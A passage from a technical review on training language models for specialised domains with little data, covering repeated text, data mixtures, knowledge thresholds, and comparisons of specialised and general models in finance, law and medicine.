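The two studies roughly agree when the specialised corpus makes up a tenth of the mixture. The finding that the amount of unique text hardly matters comes from experiments that varied that amount fourfold, and I don't expect it to hold when the corpus makes up a thousandth of the mixture.

 For a hospital with a few million tokens in a very large mixture, the German results are the closer guide.

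How well repetition works depends on the kind of text as well. Li and colleagues also held the specialised share of the mixture constant and replaced unique text with repeats. With mathematics, four readings of a quarter of the text were nearly as good as one reading of it all. With Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two readings. Across the four domains, the harder a domain was to predict, the fewer times its text could be repeated without much harm. This may be because mathematical methods recur from page to page, while an encyclopaedia article contains facts that other articles don't.

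Both teams held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas most developers lower it towards the end of a run. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that the earlier the learning rate began to fall, the fewer times data could be repeated without harming the model. Fifteen to twenty readings may therefore be too many for a run that follows the usual practice.

A mixture-of-experts design could further lower the number of readings a model tolerates. This design, now dominant for large models, uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Jha and colleagues found that the performance of these models began to suffer at four readings, while ordinary models that took the same compute to run tolerated eight. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those not in use for a given token. This isn't settled, since Li and colleagues cite work by Wu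 and colleagues that found the opposite.

### The cost to general ability

A mixture that improves a model on specialised text may make it worse on other text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used repeated documents for a tenth of the training tokens and measured the loss on general text. They kept that share fixed and varied its contents from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated very often. The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. At that setting, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute.

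The worst setting for that model was about 155 readings of 4.5 million tokens, and for a model a tenth of the size it was about 1,400. By the fitted trend, the worst setting for a model with 539 million parameters would be around 100 readings, well above the 20 that suited the German text. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would be about seven readings, which is within the range developers might choose. That last figure is a 23-fold extrapolation, and Chudnovsky and colleagues caution against using the trend as an exact prediction for very large models.

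Repeating specialised data a few times seems to have little effect on how well a model predicts other kinds of text. When Li and colleagues replaced unique mathematical text with a smaller set that the model read up to four times, the loss on news and scientific papers barely changed.

### Widening the specialised corpus

A developer who selects a specialised corpus from the web can filter strictly and repeat the documents that remain, or filter loosely and repeat less. Sedova and colleagues scored web documents for quality and compared the top 1%, which came to 26 million tokens, with larger, lower-scoring bands. After 30 billion training tokens, a model using documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for a model using the top 1%. In runs shorter than about five billion tokens, a narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, did best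 because the model hadn't yet exhausted it.

Jha and colleagues similarly found that one pass over unfiltered web text beat 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection. They expect a less strict filter to do better than either.

These results are about web text, but a firm with a small archive has a similar option. It could add supplier manuals, standards and published papers from its field before training on its own reports a twentieth time. The added documents would have to be close enough to the firm's work to be useful, and these experiments can't show whether they are.

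### Adding general text during fine-tuning

Most builders of specialised models can't change the pretraining, so they can only mix in general text during fine-tuning. Developers already do this to stop a model forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that mixing in general text also improves the model's performance on the specialised text itself.

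One study trained models with 150 million parameters on up to four billion tokens of web text and four million tokens from a target domain. Compared with fine-tuning on the target text alone, adding the right amount of web text had the same effect as having 1.87 times as much target text for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The gain was larger for domains that had more in common with the web text, from which the collection's makers had filtered out code.

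Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave smaller but useful gains. General instruction data raised a web-navigation score by up to 4.5%, and general web text raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2% when the model had 200 million tokens of Basque to learn from. Using general text for half of the fine-tuning steps doubles the compute for fine-tuning, but the extra compute is small at this scale.

A change to the learning rate helped far more than the general text did. In ordinary fine-tuning, the base model's learning rate has already fallen to nearly zero and has to rise again. When Kotha and Liang instead used one schedule for both training stages and lowered the rate only at the end, the target text had the effect of 2.8 times as much text for instruction-following, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. Someone who downloads a finished model can't do this, so Kotha and Liang ask developers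 to publish a copy saved before the learning rate falls. This would require almost nothing from developers and could greatly reduce the amount of text that data owners need.

Replay helped most when pretraining had included little text from the target domain, and it did not help when three-quarters of the target text had already been used in pretraining. This raises the question of whether the specialised text should be included in pretraining from the start.

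### Specialised text from the start of pretraining

In March 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation published a direct test. They pretrained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a specialised corpus of 300 million tokens. At 5%, pretraining repeated the corpus about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same corpus, stopping when the loss on held-out text began to rise, and compared it with a model trained on the corpus only during fine-tuning.

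They also trained a three-billion-parameter model without specialised text in its pretraining, to see how much of its advantage a smaller model could recover.

| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Pretraining tokens needed to match the ordinary model | Share of the gap between 1 and 3 billion parameters closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
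| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The smaller model beat the larger one on proofs. Accuracy on test questions also rose, by up to six percentage points in mathematics and four in music theory.

Early exposure seems to work by limiting overfitting. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five epochs. In pretraining, the model could train on the corpus 33 times, mixed with general text, and still overfit less when fine-tuning began. Adding 10 or 20% general text to the fine-tuning helped the ordinary model but didn't eliminate the difference.

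The method needs a corpus of reasonable size. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit shrank or disappeared in longer pretraining runs, because even a tiny share of music meant too many repeats. Adding the music during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better for the 30 million tokens, but still meant too many repeats for the 3 million.

The researchers argue that the method helps most in domains far from web text, but they are inconsistent about which domain is furthest. They say it is proofs when explaining the 133% figure, yet they attribute the largest fall in loss to how little music notation resembles web text. Standard measures of similarity also gave conflicting results for the three domains. Better evidence comes from a controlled test on English-to-Japanese translation, where the benefit grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers removed Japanese text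 from the general mixture.

Their case for the method is largely that it saves compute if the model is used enough. Pretraining a small model takes more compute than fine-tuning a larger one, but the small model then takes less to run. They put the break-even point at about a trillion tokens of use. A simple calculation puts it lower, at 300 billion, since pretraining takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the smaller model saves 4 × 10⁹ FLOP on each token. A hospital with 1,000 staff who each used 100,000 tokens a day would need 27 years to reach a trillion. The saving is realistic for a company with millions of users.

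The comparison also leaves out the option most data owners would choose, which is to fine-tune a downloadable model trained on far more text. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the three-billion-parameter model in this experiment was trained on only 200 billion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a firm should pretrain its own model. It does suggest that a developer who is already pretraining one should add scarce text early, though the company has a commercial interest in persuading developers to think harder about their pretraining data.

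### When to branch off specialists

Several specialised models can share one general training stage. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, asked how long that stage should be. They sorted a web collection into 16 domains, trained one model on all of them for D tokens, then made 16 copies and trained each copy on a different domain for D′ tokens, for a total of D + 16 × D′ tokens.

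A token in the shared stage can help all 16 models, but a token in a branch helps only one, so branching becomes worthwhile once a token of specialised text lowers the loss in its own domain by 16 times as much as another token of mixed text would. Larger models reach that point later. With a bigger budget, the best shared stage uses more tokens but a smaller share of the total.

For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the fitted law put the branching point at 340 billion tokens, leaving about 24 billion for each domain. On five specialised collections, including legal and medical text, the branched models had 9.3% lower perplexity on average than one model trained on the mixture throughout. They also did 1.5 to 2% better on general questions. With 2.7 billion parameters each, the branched models beat a single 6.7-billion-parameter model by 0.6% for the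 same training compute, but a user has to store all 16, about 43 billion parameters in total.

The overlap between the domains also matters. In a side experiment, a tiny model memorised two lists of random names and telephone numbers. Accuracy was highest with 20 to 40% of the training shared when the lists had nothing in common and training time was short. Branching wasted effort and had no benefit when the lists were identical.

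None of the 16 domains was short of text, so these results show how to divide compute, but not when a firm with five million tokens should branch. Usually someone else has already fixed the branching point by publishing a base model, and the firm pays only for its own branch. In the 1.3-billion-parameter example, one branch took about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fourteenth of the compute used in the shared stage. Seto and colleagues point out that the branches can be trained separately, on less specialised hardware, and that private data can stay in its owner's branch.

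## Evidence on whether the trade-off is smooth

If compute replaces text smoothly, a developer can run a few cheap trials and extrapolate from them. If the exchange has thresholds, the same trials can mislead badly, because spending just below a threshold achieves almost nothing. People who call the trade-off smooth may mean any of four things:

- Average loss changes gradually, without jumps.
- More compute always helps, or at least never hurts.
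- A model learns particular pieces of knowledge gradually.
- Scores on useful tasks follow the loss.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another.

### Average loss

In the experiments described so far, average loss bends but doesn't jump, even on the steepest part of the equal-loss curve.

Results from small models often look less orderly, which matters to developers who can only afford to experiment at that scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and traced most of the disorder to poor tuning. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see any scaling law. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

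Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An apparent jump between a handful of small runs is therefore weak evidence of a threshold. Trying more settings is practical at this scale, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

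### When more compute makes a model worse

A smooth curve can still turn upwards. In the pretraining experiment with symbolic music, models whose training text was 10% music did best at first, but their loss on held-out music began to rise after roughly 70 billion tokens. The researchers modelled this loss as the sum of two power laws, one for the loss on the training music, which keeps falling, and one for the gap between training and held-out loss, which keeps growing. Both terms change smoothly, but their sum has a minimum. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with at most 5% music and correctly predicted when the loss in the 10% run would start to rise.

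How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on the text, as Li and colleagues found with mathematics and Wikipedia.

Repeating a small part of the text can also damage what a model learns from the rest. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, whose design Chudnovsky and colleagues later adopted, repeats made up a tenth of the tokens. The repeated subset ranged from 1% of the data read 10 times to 0.01% read 1,000 times and beyond.

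The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, and far fewer or far more did much less harm. With 0.1% of the data repeated about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly on held-out text as an ordinary model with 340 million. This is probably because memorising a tiny subset takes little of the model's capacity, and a model can't memorise a large subset in a few readings. In between, the model can memorise the subset, but doing so uses much of its capacity. The worst damage came where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which supports this explanation.

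Repeating part of the training text did the most harm to models' ability to copy. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* pasted eleven times in a row. When repeated text made up 3% of training, the most harmful number of repeats left models copying only as well as models a third of their size, though on ordinary text they performed like models at most 15% smaller. The repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict that the same text will follow. A model used as a hospital assistant needs to copy accurately when it quotes a dose from a patient's notes.

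When repeated text made up 90% of training, some models' loss on held-out text fell, rose and then fell again as training went on, a pattern called double descent. When the share was 50%, loss stayed flat for a long stretch instead of rising. Someone who stopped a run during the rise would wrongly conclude that more compute would not help.

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that training on part of the data just twice could noticeably harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They assumed only 100 billion training tokens, far fewer than such a model would normally get. In a 2026 follow-up, Chudnovsky and colleagues matched the amount of text to the size of the model. The worst settings raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2%, and the peaks in loss were mostly broad. Training for longer hardly changed which number of repeats did the most harm.

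Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the hump in a simple linear regression, so it isn't specific to language models. Their regression predicts a number from only some of the inputs that determine it, and the missing inputs act as noise. Noise from different examples tends to cancel out, but every copy of an example carries the same noise, so the regression fits it as if it were a pattern. With very many copies, the regression fits the repeated examples exactly, and further copies change little.

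### Facts that a model learns suddenly

The best evidence of a real threshold comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could learn these facts only from the biographies. They varied the wording and order of the sentences, then trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of the biographies and educational web pages. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence about one of these people and checking whether it completed the fact exactly.

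| Parameters | Biographies | Share of training tokens | Times each biography appeared | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 320,000 | 25% | about 250 | near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | 20% | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | above 30% | over 300 | rises steadily with the share |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 20% | about 200 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 30% | about 75 | near zero |
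| 410 million | 1.28 million | 40% | about 100 | about 80% |

The larger model learned most of the facts from 100 readings at a 40% share, but almost none from 200 readings at a 20% share. The number of readings can't explain this, so the share itself must matter. Model size has a similar threshold. With the share fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose quickly to above 60%.

Longer training might eventually work at a low share, but the time needed soon becomes impractical as the share falls. Gu and colleagues measured how long the small model took to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above, and fitted an exponential curve. At 25%, training took more than twice as long as the curve predicted. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the threshold isn't a side effect of scoring nearly correct answers as wrong.

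Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Earlier experiments had found that a model stores about two bits of information per parameter. Training tends to use this capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose all the capacity, M bits, goes to web text. Under the usual power law, one more bit lowers the loss on web text by Aα/M^(α+1), so each extra bit is worth less as the model grows. One more bit spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by p, the probability that a given fact comes up in the biographies. With h for the biographies' share of training, storing them is the better use of a bit only when

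h × p > (1 − h) × A × α / M^(α+1)

Below this threshold, a perfectly trained model would store none of the biographies, even if it had room for them all. Above it, the model would use all additional capacity for biographies until it had stored them all. When the share is small, the critical share is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), so larger models can learn from a smaller share.

In this theory, a bit of capacity at the threshold lowers the total loss by the same amount whether the model uses it for biographies or for the rest of the mixture, so the total keeps falling at the same rate when the loss on biographies starts to drop. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly while a model goes from knowing nothing about a subject to knowing most of it.

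To test the power law, Gu and colleagues made some biographies appear more often than others and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size still learned them. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, and the measured value was 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear a fourteenth as often.

The law is only approximate. Scaled up from the 70-million-parameter result, it implies that the 410-million-parameter model, with four times as many biographies, should start learning them at a share of 15 to 18%. The actual threshold was at least 30%.

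Gu and colleagues also found some evidence in models' knowledge of real facts. They tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 14,000 questions about Wikipedia subjects, using page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in training. Larger models could reliably recall less popular facts, and the popularity cut-off again roughly followed a power law, with a different slope for each family. Page views are a crude measure of frequency, so this supports the general pattern more than the exact exponent. A threshold also appeared when the team mixed worked examples of calculating the slope between two points into the training data, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

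### What the threshold means for specialised text

The threshold comes from competition with web text. Gu and colleagues prove that when a model trains only on equally frequent facts, the lowest possible loss falls linearly with capacity until the model has stored every fact. A specialised model trained only on dense domain text can therefore use each extra parameter to store more of that text. If the same text is a small part of a web mixture, the model may learn almost none of the facts in it.

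This is a reason to be cautious about heavily diluted mixtures. In the German experiment, a model did best when only 1.9% of its training tokens were German. But grammar and common words recur on every page, whereas a component's failure temperature may appear in one report. A model trained on a diluted mixture could achieve a lower average loss on a manufacturer's reports but learn few of the rare facts that make them valuable, so the manufacturer should test for those facts directly.

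Gu and colleagues propose two ways to get facts above the threshold without giving domain text a larger share. The simpler one is to discard some documents so that the remaining facts appear more often. Accuracy over the full set reached 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the 1.28 million biographies, but fell back to nearly zero when they kept 62.5%.

The other method adds condensed versions of the facts to the training data. The team wrote short records of the name, birth date and occupation of each person in a set of real Wikipedia biographies. Adding records equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned, and adding 30% raised it about twentyfold. This is the better option for most firms because it keeps every document, but somebody has to decide in advance which facts matter.

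Starting from a base model doesn't remove the competition between domain text and web text. When the team continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20% Wikipedia biographies, the model's loss on general text rose so much that they stopped after 20 billion tokens, before it had learned many of the biographies. Fine-tuning on domain text alone avoids competition from web text, but the proof doesn't cover that case either, because a base model's capacity already holds other knowledge.

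Thresholds also make small trials unreliable. A firm that trains a tiny model on a mixture that is 5% its own text may see no benefit, even though a larger model would learn from the same mixture. Thresholds may be hard to see with real archives because some facts appear more often than others. If each fact has its own threshold, average performance across thousands of facts can rise gradually.

### Thresholds in very small models

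Earlier work looked for a minimum amount of data instead of a minimum share. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained one-layer models on addition that wraps round after 113, as hours do on a clock. Models trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples memorised them but got fewer than half of the new sums right. With around 2,000 examples, the critical size, a model memorised them within 500 steps and became almost perfect on new sums after about 3,500 steps, a delayed success known as grokking.

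On real text the change was much less abrupt. For restaurant and shop reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also started the review models with unusually large parameters and used little weight decay, to slow learning down and make the delay visible. Their results give no reason to expect a sharp threshold in the amount of data a modern language model needs.

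### Do task scores follow loss?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the dispute over sudden changes in task scores. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

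Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from the choice of score, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets credit only when all five tokens of an answer are right, raising its chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80% to 95% raises its chance of a fully correct answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this effect, finding that loss on six tasks improved while the scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer isn't a long string.

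Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text. On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

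For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. This probability can rise gradually, but it showed the same threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier, although the team argues that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. The choice of score can create jumps, but it doesn't seem to explain all of them.

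None of these thresholds is a fixed amount of compute. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA 13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. The loss threshold of 2.2 isn't universal either, since it depends on the text and the tokeniser.

The same experiment supports trading data for compute. Models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, had nearly the same scores whenever they had the same loss. If that holds generally, a larger model trained on less text is as useful as a smaller one trained on more, provided their losses match. But the experiment wasn't about scarce text, so heavy repetition may still damage abilities such as copying more than the loss indicates.

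A wider survey of tasks is less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved along a simple, predictable curve as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

Some of the other 61% of tasks also improved as loss fell, but irregularly. The 39% figure also depends on how researchers run the tests. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

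These results are easier to reconcile when we consider the training text. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. The link between loss and ability is much weaker across models with different training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' performance on six difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge.

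A measure closer to the task worked better. Patel and colleagues ran each model over solutions written by stronger models and recorded, for example, how often the next token was among its top guesses. The best combination of these statistics had a correlation of 0.81, and the best single statistic had one of 0.54. The team used known scores on other tests to weight the combination and to choose the single statistic. A manufacturer with a file of solved engineering problems could compare candidate models in a similar way, and would learn more than by comparing their loss on web pages.

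### Models of molecules and brain recordings

Results from specialised models outside ordinary language give a stronger reason for caution about loss. For *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in written molecular formulas, then tested them on predicting 36 chemical properties. The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, more data and more compute.

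Larger models generally predicted properties better. But when the team trained a model of 4.87 million parameters for four epochs, its results after fine-tuning soon stopped improving. When they froze the model at different stages and trained only a simple final layer on top, predictions for 26 of the 36 properties tended to get worse as the pretraining loss fell. Average performance peaked before the end of the first epoch.

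The decline probably happened because the model was getting better at completing formulas in ways that didn't help to predict what the molecules do. Ordinary overfitting can't explain it, because the training set had nearly 9,000 tokens per parameter and the loss kept falling even on the molecules used in the property tests.

Models of brain activity show a similar pattern. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models trained on tens of thousands of hours of electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) and tested on 23 classification tasks. One model with 46 million parameters reached an average accuracy of 59.05% at epoch 29, but only 57.07% at the last checkpoint tested in a 50-epoch run. Some of that gap may be luck, because the researchers used the task results to pick the best checkpoint. More data could also stop helping, since fitted performance peaked at about 22,000 hours of recordings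 for a model with 5.8 million parameters and 40,000 hours for one with 46 million.

Both studies trained models to fill in hidden parts of a signal and then used them to predict something else. A model that drafts engineering reports does something much closer to its pretraining task, so its pretraining loss should better predict how well it performs. A developer building a classifier of scans or molecules should test saved copies on the real task throughout training and keep the best one.

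### Answers to the four questions

In the experiments, average loss changes without jumps if the developer tunes each model properly. The compute needed to replace training text can still rise very steeply.

More compute does not always help. Training for too many epochs raises the loss on new text, and repeating a small subset of the data can damage what the model learns from the rest. These reversals are mostly gradual, so a developer who tracks held-out loss can anticipate them.

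Models do not always learn particular knowledge gradually. When web text dominates the training mixture, a model can fail to learn rare facts until their frequency or the model's size passes a threshold. The evidence for this is strong for artificial biographies but only suggestive for real archives.

Task scores often improve as loss falls, when models train on the same text and the task resembles their training. Loss is a poor basis for comparing models with different training, and for some scientific models a lower loss came with worse results.

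## Direct comparisons of specialised and general models

A hospital or manufacturer gains from its own model only if the model does some job better or more cheaply than a general model anyone can rent. Specialised models sometimes beat the best general ones, mostly on narrow tasks where the owner has examples of the right answers. General models usually match or beat them on broad professional knowledge.

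### Early evidence from finance and medicine

BloombergGPT is the best-known attempt to pretrain a specialised model. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports 50.6 billion parameters and 569 billion training tokens, which implies about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The model outperformed earlier general models on financial tasks. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for a single task. The last row of the table gives accuracy, and the others give the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

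| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks. The exception is weak evidence that financial training helped, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0 on the same task. The comparison shows that a firm could spend a frontier-sized budget on a specialised model and have a general model overtake it almost immediately. It doesn't show that the financial text was useless, because GPT-4 was probably much larger than BloombergGPT.

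The small models performed better. A simple statistical model trained on similar agreements scored highest on names. The same kind of model scored only 17.2 when trained on general text, so its advantage depended on a close match between the training text and the test.

In medicine, developers mostly took an open model and continued its pretraining on biomedical papers. Many reported gains from comparisons with models of other sizes, or from tests that gave every model the same prompt. Jeong, Mani and colleagues compared ten medical language models with the exact base models they came from in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose the prompt separately for each model, from up to 110 combinations of wording and worked examples, and resampled the test questions 10,000 times to test whether differences could be due to chance.

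| Type of question | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Some of the losses occurred because the medical models didn't answer in the required form. When the software forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions asked without examples fell to 14.6%, but their wins rose only to 16.9%. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the test's training questions gave the medical models an average lead of 1.6% on knowledge questions and no reliable lead on clinical notes.

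The most likely reason is that the extra text was public. Most of these developers used papers from PubMed, a free index of medical research, which the base models may already have been trained on. *BRIDGE* (2025), a later test on clinical text, also found that most medical models did worse than general ones. It attributed this to outdated base models and to training on papers instead of patient records. Neither result is much evidence about whether a hospital would benefit from training a model on its own notes.

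### Data that general models have never seen

The clearest recent example of a specialised model beating general ones comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. In June 2026 it published results on six tasks that its investors do every day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to them or finding where the boilerplate in an email begins; Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes the work. General models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised the average to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled documents. It reached 84.7%, making 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model, at a 13.8-fold lower running cost per task.

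The report explains how Bridgewater's documents were labelled but not how many there were, which is what another data owner would most want to know. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, and models trained on them did badly. The team then trained a model on the bought labels and sent its investors, who were expert but expensive, only the documents where the model's label differed from the bought one.

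Good labels weren't enough either. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the model reached 73.5% accuracy, below the best general model. The final method changed the loss function, alternated batches between the six tasks, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a good earlier version. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%. A firm with equally good labels but a less skilled team could therefore have concluded that customisation doesn't work.

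"Accuracy" here means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors. The general models could learn those investors' preferences only from written instructions, so their lower scores don't mean that they understand finance badly. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the two firms' internal evaluation, and both firms gain from the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus.

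C3 AI, which sells business software, had a similar problem with code. Its programs rely on an in-house system that public training data doesn't cover. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that letting models look up the documentation gave a pass rate of 11% on C3's internal coding test. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. C3 has since trained its own model, Narwhal, on proprietary code and documentation. These results show why C3 wanted a specialised model, but without a pass rate for Narwhal, we can't tell how good it is.

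*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained to sort one hospital's online patient requests. It beat a general model with seven billion parameters and a medical model, neither of which had been trained on the hospital's data. The comparison was uneven, as the researchers say, and neither of the other models was a frontier model. But sorting the requests depends on the hospital's own administrative rules, which more medical knowledge doesn't supply.

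### A legal model and its database

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has gone much further than fine-tuning. It continued pretraining the open model Qwen3.5-397B on a 200-billion-token mixture that included its own legal, tax and news text, then trained the model to do research with the company's search tools. The model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so one pass over the mixture takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train BloombergGPT.

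Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, the company's technical report, give average scores for the finished model, its base and several rivals:

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B (the base) | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| General ability | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Coding (part of general ability) | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Thomson's gain over its base model is the best evidence here that the training worked. The gain in law is five points, and most of it comes from a few tests. On a test of long legal assignments, the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. Thomson performed about as well as frontier models in law and much worse in coding. The main table omits Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were already available.

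Thomson looks stronger in a blind study in which experts rated over 3,000 conversations. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 33% of the time. However, Thomson could search Thomson Reuters' legal databases, while its rivals could search only the open web. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports the company's results from a separate test in which all four models could search the same content. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89. At least one general model therefore did better, and most of Thomson's advantage on legal questions probably comes from the databases.

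For anyone with a valuable archive, connecting a rented model to it takes far less work than training a model on it. The final Thomson training run cost under $450,000 in computing, but the whole effort cost about $40 million over two years, including staff and failed experiments. Lorica reports that the model handles only 5 to 10% of the work in the company's legal assistant, mostly reviewing contracts in bulk, while Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models handle the rest.

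Thomson Reuters also has a commercial interest in the model. It told reporters it is "very open" to licensing it, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

### Medicine against current general models

Medicine has more outside tests than finance or law, and general models outperform specialised ones in most of them. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as doctors in consultations with simulated patients, built from the hospital records of 437 real patients. An AI evaluator took off points for failings that physicians had listed, such as repeating a question or ignoring a vague answer, and clinicians checked its work.

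| Model | Type | Parameters | Overall score (out of 5) | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | General | Undisclosed | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 1.6 trillion | 3.63 | 2.99 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Medical | 72 billion | 3.57 | 2.86 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Medical | 32 billion | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | General | Undisclosed | 3.51 | 3.04 |
| MedGemma | Medical | 27 billion | 3.41 | 2.87 |

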